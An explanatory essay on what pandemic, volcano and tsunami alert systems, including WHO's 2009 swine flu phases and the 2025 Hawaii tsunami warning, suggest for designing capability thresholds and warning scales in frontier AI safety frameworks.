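# What pandemic, volcano, earthquake and tsunami alerts teach about AI capability warnings

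## How alert systems and AI capability triggers work

An alert system monitors a danger and warns people early enough for them to protect themselves. Volcano observatories, tsunami warning centres, weather services and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, all run alert systems. Many of these bodies publish a scale of alert levels, which show how dangerous the agency judges the situation to be. New Zealand's 2020 COVID-19 scale had four levels: prepare, reduce, restrict and lockdown. Each level also came with rules for work, school and travel.

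Since 2023, companies that build the most advanced AI models have been setting up similar systems. A company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards if it finds them. A capability trigger is a finding about an AI system's abilities that should set off a stated response. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the trigger fires, and the developer sets it in advance. AI developers have only a few years' experience with such triggers, while hazard agencies have decades of experience with alerts, including during disasters.

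### From monitoring to action

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the United Nations surveyed the world's warning systems. Its report divided a good system into four elements: risk knowledge, a monitoring and warning service, communication, and the capability to respond (Fearnley and Dixon, 2020, *Early Warning Systems for Pandemics*). A single warning is easier to follow from start to finish in five steps: someone monitors the danger, assesses the readings, sets an alert level and tells people, who then act. A failure at any step can waste the work done at the others, and each step has failed at least once.

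1. Monitor. No tsunami warning system covered the Indian Ocean in 2004. One analyst whom Fearnley and Dixon cite argued that a system could have prevented an estimated 230,000 deaths in eleven countries. That is surely too high, since it is roughly the whole death toll and the people nearest the earthquake had only minutes.
2. Assess. Health authorities reacted slowly to the SARS virus in 2003 and again to the COVID-19 virus in the winter of 2019–20. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, independent reviews of both outbreaks found the same mistake: officials waited for "sufficient" evidence of how the disease spread.
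3. Set a level. WHO's scale in the 2009 swine flu pandemic tracked how far the virus had spread, so nobody could read off from the top level how ill it would make people.
4. Tell people. WHO raised the alarm over COVID-19 in January 2020. Some governments, as *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* recounts, did not understand what the word "pandemic" signified. They had received the message and could not use it.
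5. Act. Few countries responded to that alarm at once. Many ignored WHO's suggestions to start testing and social distancing quickly, in some cases because they did not want to disrupt livelihoods and the economy.

The middle of the chain is less scientific than it looks. Fearnley and Dixon, drawing on research into volcano alerts, report that scientists often struggle to work out from their data what a hazard is doing. The decision to move between levels then depends more on negotiation over political, economic and environmental risks than on the data.

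### Lead time, response time and the four outcomes

A warning can come too late even when every part of the system works. Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the harm. Response time is the time needed to detect the danger, decide, tell people and finish protecting them. If a coastal town needs two hours for all of that and the wave arrives forty minutes after the warning, many people will still be in the town when the water comes.

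Once the event has come, or failed to come, a warning decision has one of four outcomes.

| | A harmful event follows | No harmful event follows |
|---|---|---|
| Timely warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No timely warning | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by a harmful event. A miss is a harmful event that occurs without a timely warning, so a tsunami counts as a miss if the siren sounds only after the wave has struck.

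False reassurance is an official message that people are safe when the evidence does not show it. It counts as a miss if disaster follows and as correct silence if nothing happens. The miss is probably worse than one caused by silence, because people who would have left on their own may stay. If nothing happens, nobody learns that the official was guessing.

The table suits tsunamis better than AI because a tsunami comes whether or not anyone warns of it. An AI developer that acts on a trigger is usually trying to prevent the harm, so a year without harm afterwards doesn't by itself show whether the trigger was a hit or a false alarm.

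### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters use the cost-loss rule to decide how likely a danger must be before it is worth acting on. Under this rule, protection is worthwhile when the probability of harm (*p*) times the loss that protection avoids (*L*) exceeds the cost of protecting (*C*), or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

If protecting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20, it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%. Over a hundred occasions with a 3% probability of harm, protecting every time costs 100, while doing nothing costs 60 on average (three events at 20 each), so doing nothing is better. At 10%, protecting every time still costs 100, but doing nothing costs 200 on average.

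At a probability of 6%, the rule favours protection even though 94 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms. So a long run of false alarms does not by itself show that the threshold is badly set.

*L* is the loss that protection would prevent, which can be much smaller than the total loss. If the warning comes so late that protection can prevent only half the loss, *L* falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. If there is no time to protect anything, protective action isn't justified at any probability.

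Rogers et al. (2020), who applied lessons from weather warnings to COVID-19, observed that, in hindsight, mitigation would have cost very little compared with what the pandemic destroyed, so more should have been done. In hindsight *p* is 1, but a health ministry in January 2020 had to apply the rule with a probability it could defend at the time. Rogers et al. also point out that people tend to underestimate the impact of highly improbable events. The calculation also requires a value judgement, because somebody has to put lives and economic damage on one scale.

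### The AI triggers that exist

Applying the cost-loss rule directly to AI would mean setting a limit on risk, expressed as a stated probability of a stated amount of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, finds this very hard to put into practice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), because AI has little historical data and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. A limit on the computing power used in training is far easier to measure, but some small models may be dangerous and many large ones harmless. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and the Forum found that they are the most common type. They stand in for *p* and *L*, which nobody can yet estimate well. They also leave out much of what determines actual harm, such as who gets access to the model and what they connect it to.

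By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how developers will test for and respond to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. The most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Magic and xAI had thresholds but did not state this intention, so their tests may underestimate what a model can do.

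Most of the thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In the December 2025 versions, a model reached OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. Somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful or significant, so much of the difficulty is in assessment, the second link of the chain. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young. xAI and Magic relied more on benchmark scores.

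OpenAI's framework had two capability levels. A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

Regulators have started to shape these scales. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement is sensible because a scale can give no further warning once the model has reached its top tier. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds.

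On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company judged that, with suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. OpenAI had warned earlier that the model might reach this level. Some developers apply a threshold's safeguards at that earlier stage because they cannot rule out that the model has crossed it, a practice called precautionary activation. OpenAI handled all five links of the chain: it tested the model, interpreted the results, chose the level, told the public and designed the safeguards.

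Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was also redrafting its framework as Astra neared the threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. That overhead is a rare public indication of *C* in the cost-loss rule. In November, OpenAI added further requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, including safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a model is safe) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release.

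State laws add a different kind of trigger, the duty to report an incident. California's law includes this duty, and New York's RAISE Act will add one on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same date. These duties begin after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability threshold should trigger beforehand. An incident report can still give lead time to people the harm has not yet reached, much as an earthquake reading gives a distant coast time to prepare for a tsunami.

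### Calls for a public warning system

No government appears to run a public alert scale for AI like those for volcanoes. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, told a summit in Canberra on 14 September 2026 that an early warning system for AI was "what we are missing at the moment". She said such a system existed for cyber threats, but nobody had yet formalised one for AI. According to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026), she wanted intelligence and security agencies to work with AI companies to identify risks early. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said the same day that he did not favour leaving the guardrails to the companies or to the superpowers.

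The United States and China were meanwhile discussing their own warning arrangement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for such incidents, in statements that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. But Bessent described the notification process as something he still planned to propose in an interview that Brown (2026) covered in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* on 3 October. He said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also said the US government's own reviews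 of new models remained voluntary, though the administration reserved the right to intervene if a lab pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

The two countries have so far agreed on the fourth link, telling, but have published very little about the others. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes summarises, warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

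### Why look at natural hazards

AI developers' position is closer to that of volcanologists than to that of aviation regulators. Aviation regulators set explicit limits, such as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. These limits work, but they rest on plentiful data and well-understood failures, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and AI developers have neither. Volcanologists often have to make urgent decisions from ambiguous readings, and the people who must respond do not share their training.

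Researchers have tried to apply lessons from one kind of warning system to another before. In May 2020, Fearnley and Dixon asked what pandemic planners could learn from natural hazards. They had searched four international documents on epidemic preparedness and found the word "warning" only twice. They granted that a pandemic unfolds differently from an eruption or a flood and requires different monitoring and different public behaviour. But they argued that the comparison was worth making because the same government bodies, industries and publics have to cope with all of these hazards. They wanted planners to set up regular discussions between the people who issue alerts and the people who use them, and to standardise alert levels while allowing for local conditions.

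Much of that reasoning extends to AI, since a ministry or hospital would handle an AI warning with the same staff and habits as a storm warning. It extends less well to monitoring, because AI companies measure models they own, which has no parallel in volcano monitoring. When Fearnley and Dixon argued in their editorial for trying the transfer, nobody could yet test the result, and New Zealand's scale, which they praised, had not yet been evaluated. By the time Fearnley returned to the subject in *Lessons from volcano warnings in predicting the next pandemic*, WHO and its independent panel had judged the world's pandemic warning system a failure, and there was still no standardised alert system for viruses that cross borders.

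## Choosing what the alert measures: WHO's pandemic phases and the 2009 swine flu

The designer of an alert scale has to decide what it measures before setting any levels. In 2009, WHO's six-phase scale for influenza pandemics measured how far a new virus had spread. That year a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, spread around the world within weeks but made most of the people it infected only mildly ill. WHO still declared the top phase, which triggered contracts that several European governments had signed to buy vaccine.

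The most detailed account is *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), written by a Review Committee of outside experts. WHO appointed the committee and published its report, so it should be read with some caution. But the committee had unrestricted access to internal documents and found a good deal to criticise.

### What phases 4, 5 and 6 meant

WHO groups its member countries into six regions, and the upper phases depended on how many countries and regions had outbreaks.

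| Phase | Criterion | Action in affected countries | Action elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | An influenza virus of animal origin passes between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain the outbreak at its source | Get ready to respond |
| 5 | The same virus sustains community outbreaks in at least two countries of one WHO region | Carry out the national pandemic plan | Get ready for an imminent response |
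| 6 | The virus also sustains community outbreaks in at least one country of another region | Same as Phase 5 | Same as Phase 5 |

None of the criteria concerns how ill people become. In principle a virus that gave everyone a runny nose could have reached Phase 6.

The six phases called for only three sets of actions. In Phases 1 to 3, countries were to write and rehearse their plans. In Phase 4, health workers would attempt "rapid containment", using antiviral drugs and quarantine to stop the virus where it first appeared. Planners thought they would have three weeks at most to do this. Phases 5 and 6 shared the third set of actions.

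WHO left severity out because the experts it consulted in 2008 expected severity to differ between countries, change over time and be very hard to judge from early data. Officials can, by contrast, observe outbreaks in a second region. The United States already had a five-step severity index based on the share of patients who die, running from under 0.1% to over 2%, but WHO decided that no fixed index could work for the whole world. It promised instead to assess severity separately as mild, intermediate or severe, but did not define those terms.

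### From Phase 3 to Phase 6

WHO's Emergency Committee held its first meeting, by telephone, on 25 April 2009. Mexico had reported nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths, and the United States had confirmed a few cases. On the committee's advice, Director-General Margaret Chan declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. She left the pandemic phase at 3. WHO posted its revised phase criteria online the same day, so countries had no time to get used to them.

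On 27 April, with new cases in Canada, Spain and the United Kingdom, WHO moved to Phase 4. Containment was the only action specific to that phase, but WHO announced the same day that the virus had already spread too widely to contain.

WHO moved to Phase 5 on 29 April, when nine countries had 148 confirmed cases between them. Japan, in a different region from Mexico and the United States, had 129 confirmed cases by 18 May, although a case count doesn't show whether a virus is spreading through the community. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 cases. WHO declared Phase 6, and with it a pandemic, on 11 June, 43 days after Phase 5. WHO's Review Committee concluded that WHO had held back until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The dates fit that conclusion much better than some critics' later accusation that WHO had rushed.

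WHO tried hard to prevent a misunderstanding of Phase 6. Two days before the declaration, its assistant director-general, Keiji Fukuda, told reporters that the phase would mean the virus was spreading more widely, not that more people were getting seriously ill. Chan described the pandemic as "moderate" when she declared it. Most patients were recovering without medical care, and hospitals in most countries were coping.

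WHO kept its alert at phase 6 until 10 August 2010. The alert was at that phase both in September 2009, when flu activity in the United States was above its seasonal level, and in June 2010, when the worst had probably passed in many parts of the world.

### What anyone knew about severity

The share of cases that ended in death varied widely in the early figures. On 29 April Mexico reported 7 deaths among 26 confirmed cases (27%) and 84 deaths among 1,551 suspected cases (about 5%). The United States had one death among 64 confirmed cases, and all 13 confirmed patients in Canada had mild illness. By 18 May, 2.2% of confirmed cases in Mexico had died (68 of 3,103), compared with 0.1% in the United States (5 of 5,123), still a twentyfold difference.

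None of these percentages is the death rate of the disease. Doctors tend to test the sickest people first, so early counts leave out most mild cases and make a virus look deadlier than it is. Early counts can also make it look less deadly, because some of the patients counted may still die. Hospital figures were also hard to compare, because Mexico at first hospitalised every patient to slow the spread, while other countries had few beds.

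The Mexican hospital data were alarming even so. Of 899 patients hospitalised between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. That was about 24 people, or 2.7% of all the hospitalised patients, and nobody knew how many other people had been infected but not hospitalised. Anyone who heard only "41%" could easily have mistaken it for the virus's death rate. Many of the patients were young, which is unusual for influenza. In Canada the death rate among the critically ill was about a third of Mexico's, which doctors still found worrying.

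Some experts tried to estimate the risk as a whole. On 29 April, a group at Imperial College London told WHO confidentially that its best guess was a pandemic comparable to the one in 1957, which killed between one and four million people, or perhaps a little worse. In August, a council of scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. WHO's Review Committee said the midpoint and the top of that range were both about five times too high, which implies a true figure of around 12,000.

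The worldwide death toll depends heavily on the method of counting. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) cites WHO's figure of 17,919 laboratory-confirmed deaths by 25 April 2010. But most people who die of influenza are never tested. Epidemiologists later modelled the uncounted deaths and estimated a first-year total of between 150,000 and 575,000, roughly what ordinary influenza kills in a year. The victims were much younger than usual. In the United States, 87% were under 65. Compared with a typical flu season, the risk of death was seven times higher for children and twelve times higher for working-age adults.

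"Moderate" was therefore a fair description, and WHO had been using similar language for a month. On 11 May its website described the illness outside Mexico as very mild in otherwise healthy people. WHO's statements about severity were mostly restrained. The impression of catastrophe came largely from the word "pandemic", the top number on the scale, and ten years of planning for something much worse.

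### The quarrel over the definition

For more than six years, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had opened with a sentence about a new virus causing epidemics worldwide with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, five weeks before it declared a pandemic, WHO deleted that phrase without noting the change on the page. The next day it added that pandemics could be mild or severe. WHO said its web manager had found the wording during a routine review and judged that it described a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu. A CNN reporter had also been asking WHO about the sentence.

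Critics linked the edit to the pandemic declaration. In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, introduced a motion entitled "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of 47 countries at the time that is separate from the European Union. The assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British member, to investigate. Flynn reported that some experts believed WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had removed severity as a condition from its description of the phases in May 2009. He also objected to WHO's refusal to name its Emergency Committee's members or disclose their interests.

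The assembly endorsed his committee's conclusions on 24 June 2010. PACE (2010) said there was "overwhelming evidence" that WHO had vastly overrated the pandemic's seriousness. Its resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), also criticized the European Union's health authorities and national governments.

WHO denied that it had changed any definition of a pandemic, and it was right, because it had never had one. Its Review Committee found no explicit definition in the preparedness plans of 1999, 2005 and 2009, only descriptions of when each phase begins.

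But those accounts had changed. Under the 1999 plan, WHO was to declare a pandemic only if the pattern of disease showed that serious illness and death were likely in at least one part of the population. Under the 2005 plan, WHO could consider severity, among other factors, when distinguishing Phases 3, 4 and 5. The 2009 plan left severity out of the phases. The plans also differed on which viruses counted. The 2005 plan required a subtype that had not circulated among people for decades, so the 2009 strain would arguably not have qualified, because other H1N1 viruses were already circulating.

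The dates don't support the theory that WHO rewrote its rules for this virus. It had worked on the 2009 plan for 17 months and had received more than 600 public comments on a draft in late 2008. The May edit changed a web page that had no effect on the phase criteria. But the critics were right that severity had gradually dropped out of WHO's test for a pandemic, and that WHO had continued to tell the public otherwise for years.

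The Review Committee thought the silent edit had invited suspicion of a hidden change, and that WHO's reluctance to admit its part in the confusion had increased that suspicion. WHO has tracked and dated its web revisions since May 2009.

AI developers can easily end up in the same position. OpenAI was redrafting its safety framework in August 2026 while its model Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A revision made at such a time may well be an improvement, as WHO's arguably was. Outsiders can judge that only if the developer keeps both the old and new versions public, dates them and explains each change to a threshold.

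### A label for spread that set off spending

Several European countries had what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with drug companies, under which they would buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic. WHO decided whether to declare one, but it had no control over what others had made conditional on that decision.

The arrangement had made sense for H5N1, the virus that governments feared and had planned around. It had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but seldom passed between people. If it had started to spread easily, that would have been reason enough to buy vaccine for everybody. The people who wrote the contracts assumed that a pandemic would be severe, so they could treat spread as a measure of danger. H1N1 spread as they had feared but was far less lethal than H5N1.

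To apply the cost-loss rule, a government needs to estimate both *p*, the probability of harm, and *L*, the loss that vaccination would avoid. It can infer a lot about *p* from the spread of a virus, because a virus that is established in two regions will almost certainly arrive. It can infer almost nothing about *L*. Suppose that vaccinating a population costs 1 and that the virus is certain to come. WHO would declare Phase 6 whether vaccination would avoid a loss of 20 or a loss of 0.5, but the government should buy the vaccine only in the first case.

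Some critics suspected that vaccine makers had pushed WHO into declaring a pandemic, but the Review Committee found no evidence of this. The design would have had the same weakness even if every adviser had been impartial.

Fixing this by making such contracts wait for proof that the disease is severe would have been dangerous. WHO's Review Committee points out that severity was still very uncertain in the middle of 2009, well after countries needed to place their orders. The first doses were ready in late September, 20 weeks after scientists isolated the virus. If the virus had been highly lethal, a government that waited until July or August for proof would have received its vaccine after much of the autumn wave had passed.

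A contract in stages would probably have worked better. A government could pay to reserve production at Phase 5 and buy enough vaccine for health workers and high-risk groups at Phase 6. On a fixed later date, it could decide how much more to order, based on what was then known about severity. Staging would also have made it easier to adjust to other surprises, such as the trial finding that one dose was enough in most situations. Planners had expected to need two, and some countries ended up with unused batches.

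AI safety frameworks have automatic consequences too, since developers commit to safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The developer writes both the threshold and the response, so it can keep them matched. A mismatch is more likely when other organizations base their own decisions on the rating. A procurement office might ban any model that its developer has rated "High", or an insurer might raise its premiums. OpenAI's "High" level for biology means that a model could help a novice create a known threat, so it is a poor guide to how risky the same model is in a hospital's billing department.

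### The committee's diagnosis and the repairs

The Review Committee called the phase structure "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than distinct responses. It thought the phases were more useful for planning than for running an emergency. It also criticised WHO for not describing severity in a consistent and measurable way. WHO had used "mild" and "moderate" without defining them, sometimes for a patient's illness and sometimes for the whole pandemic.

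It proposed to cut the scale to as few as three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted WHO to measure severity separately instead of writing it into the definition of a pandemic. WHO would define words such as "moderate" numerically, use indicators agreed in advance, such as hospitalisation rates and deaths, and state how uncertain each estimate was. It also urged WHO to do this for every influenza epidemic, which may be its most useful suggestion. Officials who rate severity every winter will have a baseline and some practice when a new virus appears, whereas in 2009 many countries did not know what a normal year looked like.

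WHO adopted much of this. In 2013 it replaced the six phases with four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and told countries to base their actions on their own assessment of the risk. Its later method for assessing influenza severity gives separate ratings for how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health services and society.

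These repairs applied only to influenza. For every other disease, WHO still had a single formal alarm, the public health emergency of international concern, and COVID-19 exposed its limits. When the Emergency Committee first discussed the new coronavirus in January 2020, its members were divided, and some objected to having only a yes-or-no choice. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency a week later. This was the highest alarm then available under international law, as WHO's *Six years after COVID-19’s global alarm* (2026) notes, so he had nothing stronger to declare when the virus spread across the world. He called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, but the word had no legal meaning in the regulations.

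WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024 and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force on 19 September 2025. A communicable disease has to meet four conditions, in addition to being an international emergency already:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
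- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, coordinated international action across the whole of government and society.

The condition about health systems is the main improvement on the 2009 phases, because a disease can no longer reach the top level by spreading alone. Swine flu might well have failed that condition on the evidence available on 11 June 2009, since hospitals in most countries were coping. But the words "at high risk" leave room for argument, and an official looking at the Mexican hospital data in early May could have made a reasonable case that the condition was met.

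The new level addresses only part of the COVID-19 criticism. Committee members who hesitated in January 2020 might have agreed to something less than a full emergency, but the amendments put the new level above the existing alarm, and member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below that alarm. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany, Brazil and Canada, rejected the 2024 amendments as a whole, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the change first. WHO can still declare a pandemic emergency despite these rejections.

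WHO appears not to have declared a pandemic emergency so far. It considered doing so in May 2026, during an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO's *Headlines* list the outbreak as an international emergency from 17 May. China Daily (2026) reported that the Emergency Committee met two days later and agreed with Tedros that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. He rated the risk as high nationally and regionally and low globally. Ebola is far deadlier to those it infects than the 2009 influenza was, but WHO kept it off the top level because it had not spread widely. Judging spread and severity separately worked as intended in this case, but WHO has not yet had to do so in the harder case of a virus that spreads everywhere before its severity is known.

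The old problem with automatic consequences may return. Some obligations in the separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members negotiated alongside the amendments, take effect when the director-general makes a declaration under the regulations. This time, at least, the criteria for a declaration include an outbreak's effects.

### Capability, estimated risk or observed harm

A trigger for an AI warning can be based on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk it poses, or harm that has already happened. The 2009 pandemic had a rough equivalent of each.

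| Basis of the threshold | Rough equivalent in 2009 | What it showed early | How it misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Laboratory tests on the virus | By 7 May, that seasonal vaccine gave no protection and that two older drugs did not work | Could not show how many people would die |
| Estimated risk | Imperial College's best guess; the US scenario | On 29 April, a pandemic like that of 1957 or slightly worse | US scenario about five times too high |
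| Observed harm | Counts of cases and deaths | Death rates from 27% down to zero on the same day | Severe cases came to light first |

The table leaves out WHO's phases because they measured something else, the number of places the virus had reached. The closest equivalent for an AI model is access, meaning how many people can use it and who they are. AI developers have so far made the opposite choice from WHO, basing their capability thresholds on how much damage a model could do. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, these thresholds don't account for who has access to the model.

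A made-up case shows how the timing differs. In March a developer finds that its new model can write working attacks on the software that controls water plants. In April it gives twenty vetted security firms access. In June it releases the model to the public with filters it believes will stop misuse. In August a criminal group gets around the filters and shuts down a water plant.

A capability threshold would fire in March, five months before the harm. It requires only a test that brings out what the model can do, without victims or a forecast. This is a large advantage over public health, where officials learn what a virus does mainly by watching it infect people. One weakness is that the test result is the same in March, when only a few employees can use the model, and in June, when anyone can. Another is that a developer whose test fails to bring out the ability will report that the threshold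 is far away.

A threshold on estimated risk would probably fire in June, when access widened, or it might fire in March if the developer thought that someone could steal the model. This is in principle the best of the three thresholds, because it is the only one that includes everything the cost-loss rule requires. But the developer has to estimate the chance that criminals will defeat its filters, and it has every reason to hope that the chance is low. Public health experts could reason from the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, and the US advisers still described a scenario whose midpoint was five times too high. An AI developer has no such record for water plants.

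A threshold on observed harm would trigger an alert in August, too late for the people whose water stopped, though it could still help the owners of other plants. Harm thresholds make sense where incidents are small and numerous, as with fraud, because early cases give people time to prepare for later ones, but the first biological attack could itself be catastrophic.

For severe harms, then, capability is the safest basis for the first trigger, because only capability, of the three measures, reliably leaves time to act. Adding estimates of risk is most justified at the next decision, when a developer chooses how widely to release a model that has already crossed the threshold. Even a rough estimate is useful there, provided that the developer publishes the range and revises it. Reports of harm can then show whether the estimate was accurate.

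### Publishing ability, access and harm separately

A developer or a government could convey more by publishing three numbers instead of one: one for the model's ability, one for access to it and one for the harm it has done. For the water-plant case, they would be as follows.

| Month | Ability | Access | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | High | Staff only | None known |
| April | High | Vetted firms | None known |
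| June | High | Public | None known |
| August | High | Public | Serious |

The ability column shows nothing new after March. Adding the access column clearly shows the jump in June, when a water company most needs to know about it.

The events of 2009 raise a serious objection to this. On 11 June, WHO announced two readings, Phase 6 for spread and "moderate" for severity, having explained the difference beforehand. The public and politicians mostly paid attention to the first. "Moderate" had no definition, so nobody could check it or write it into a contract, while Phase 6 had precise criteria and vaccine orders tied to it. If three AI scales are published together, journalists and buyers will probably focus on whichever has the highest reading or whichever a law refers to.

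The harm column could also give readers false reassurance. The entry is "None known" for five months, and an executive who wants to release the model can point to it each time. It may mean that the safeguards are working, that nobody has tried anything yet, or that a victim has not noticed. A note of who has been looking, and for how long, would make the entry less misleading. Developers know their own test results and can count their own users, but they would depend on the water company or the police to tell them about the attack.

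Access is hard to measure once a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. Anyone can copy the file, and the developer cannot take it back. The access reading for such a model reaches its maximum on the first day and stays there, so the developer has to base the decision to publish on the model's ability and a forecast of how people will use it.

Separate scales still seem worth having, if each response is tied to specific readings. Protection against theft should depend on ability alone, because a thief can make a staff-only model public overnight. Filters and identity checks should depend on both ability and access. A warning to water companies could go out as soon as a model with high ability was about to reach the public, without waiting for the harm reading to rise. A report of serious harm should be grounds for tightening any of these measures,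 but a lack of such reports should never be enough to relax them.

The scales also need to be short. Three scales with four steps each give 64 combinations, which is more than a safety team has different responses for. WHO's six phases led to only three sets of actions. OpenAI's two capability levels do better, since each has its own requirements. An access scale could have just three steps (staff, vetted users and the public), because a developer would do something different at each.

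## Working out how much warning the response needs: tsunami warnings

After choosing what an alert measures, a designer has to decide how early it must fire, which depends on how long the response takes. Tsunami warnings show this clearly because the wave's arrival time can be calculated and the agencies record their actions minute by minute.

### The time budget

For a town in a tsunami's path, spare time is whatever remains once the response is complete:

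spare time = arrival time − (time to detect + decide + tell + evacuate)

The same sum gives the last moment at which officials can decide and still get everyone out:

latest decision time = arrival time − (time to tell + evacuate)

Until then they can afford to gather more evidence. After that, more checking means that some people will not get away.

The arrival time depends on distance and speed. The crests of a tsunami are often more than a hundred kilometres apart, so even a deep ocean is shallow by comparison. In that case the wave's speed depends only on gravity (*g*, 9.81 metres per second squared) and the depth of the water (*h*):

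speed = √(*g* × *h*)

A tsunami travels at 198 metres per second, or about 710 km/h, in water 4,000 m deep, and at about 36 km/h in water 10 m deep. The University of Edinburgh's *Pacific tsunami shows the power of early warning systems* compares these speeds to a jet plane's and a car's, and warns that nobody can outrun even the slowed wave.

At 710 km/h, a tsunami takes seven hours to cross 5,000 km of ocean. If the fault is only 100 km offshore, under water that averages 1,000 m deep, the wave arrives in 17 minutes. The same town can have 25 times as long to respond to the distant earthquake as to the nearby one. For the nearest faults, an official warning may come too late to help. Ryan Derby, an emergency manager in Humboldt County, California, told the Lost Coast Outpost that when people feel strong or long shaking, "the earthquake is the community's warning".

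### Hawaii in July 2025

At 1:25 pm Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Eight minutes later, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) in Honolulu put Hawaii under a tsunami watch, which means people should get ready. At 2:43 pm it upgraded the watch to a warning, which means people should act.

Hanalei, on Kauai, is about 4,800 km from the epicentre, and the warning centre expected the first wave there 5 hours 45 minutes after the earthquake. That is an average speed of about 830 km/h. The formula gives this speed for water 5,500 m deep, which is a reasonable depth for the North Pacific.

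*29 July 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami* (McCreery, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) describes what officials did in the meantime. The table combines the paper's timeline with the centre's bulletins.

| Hawaii time | Since the earthquake | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:33 pm | 8 min | Tsunami watch; first magnitude estimate of 8.0 |
| 2:03 pm | 38 min | Nearest deep-ocean sensor records a wave of 0.9 m |
| 2:17 pm | 52 min | Centre raises the magnitude to 8.7 |
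| 2:43 pm | 1 h 18 min | Tsunami warning |
| 3:25 pm | 2 h | First sirens |
| 4:17 pm | 2 h 52 min | All counties have finished ordering evacuations |
| 7:10 pm | 5 h 45 min | Expected first wave at Hanalei |
| 7:23 pm | 5 h 58 min | First effects seen at Hanalei |
| 10:38 pm | 9 h 13 min | Centre lowers the warning to an advisory |

Detecting and deciding took 78 minutes, and telling people took another 94, measured to the last county's order. That left 173 minutes before the first wave. If clearing the shore takes two hours, the state had 53 minutes to spare, so the centre could have issued its warning as late as 3:36 pm.

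Alerting the public took longer than the scientific analysis. The city of Honolulu sent its own evacuation message four minutes after the warning, but the state's first siren didn't sound for another 38 minutes.

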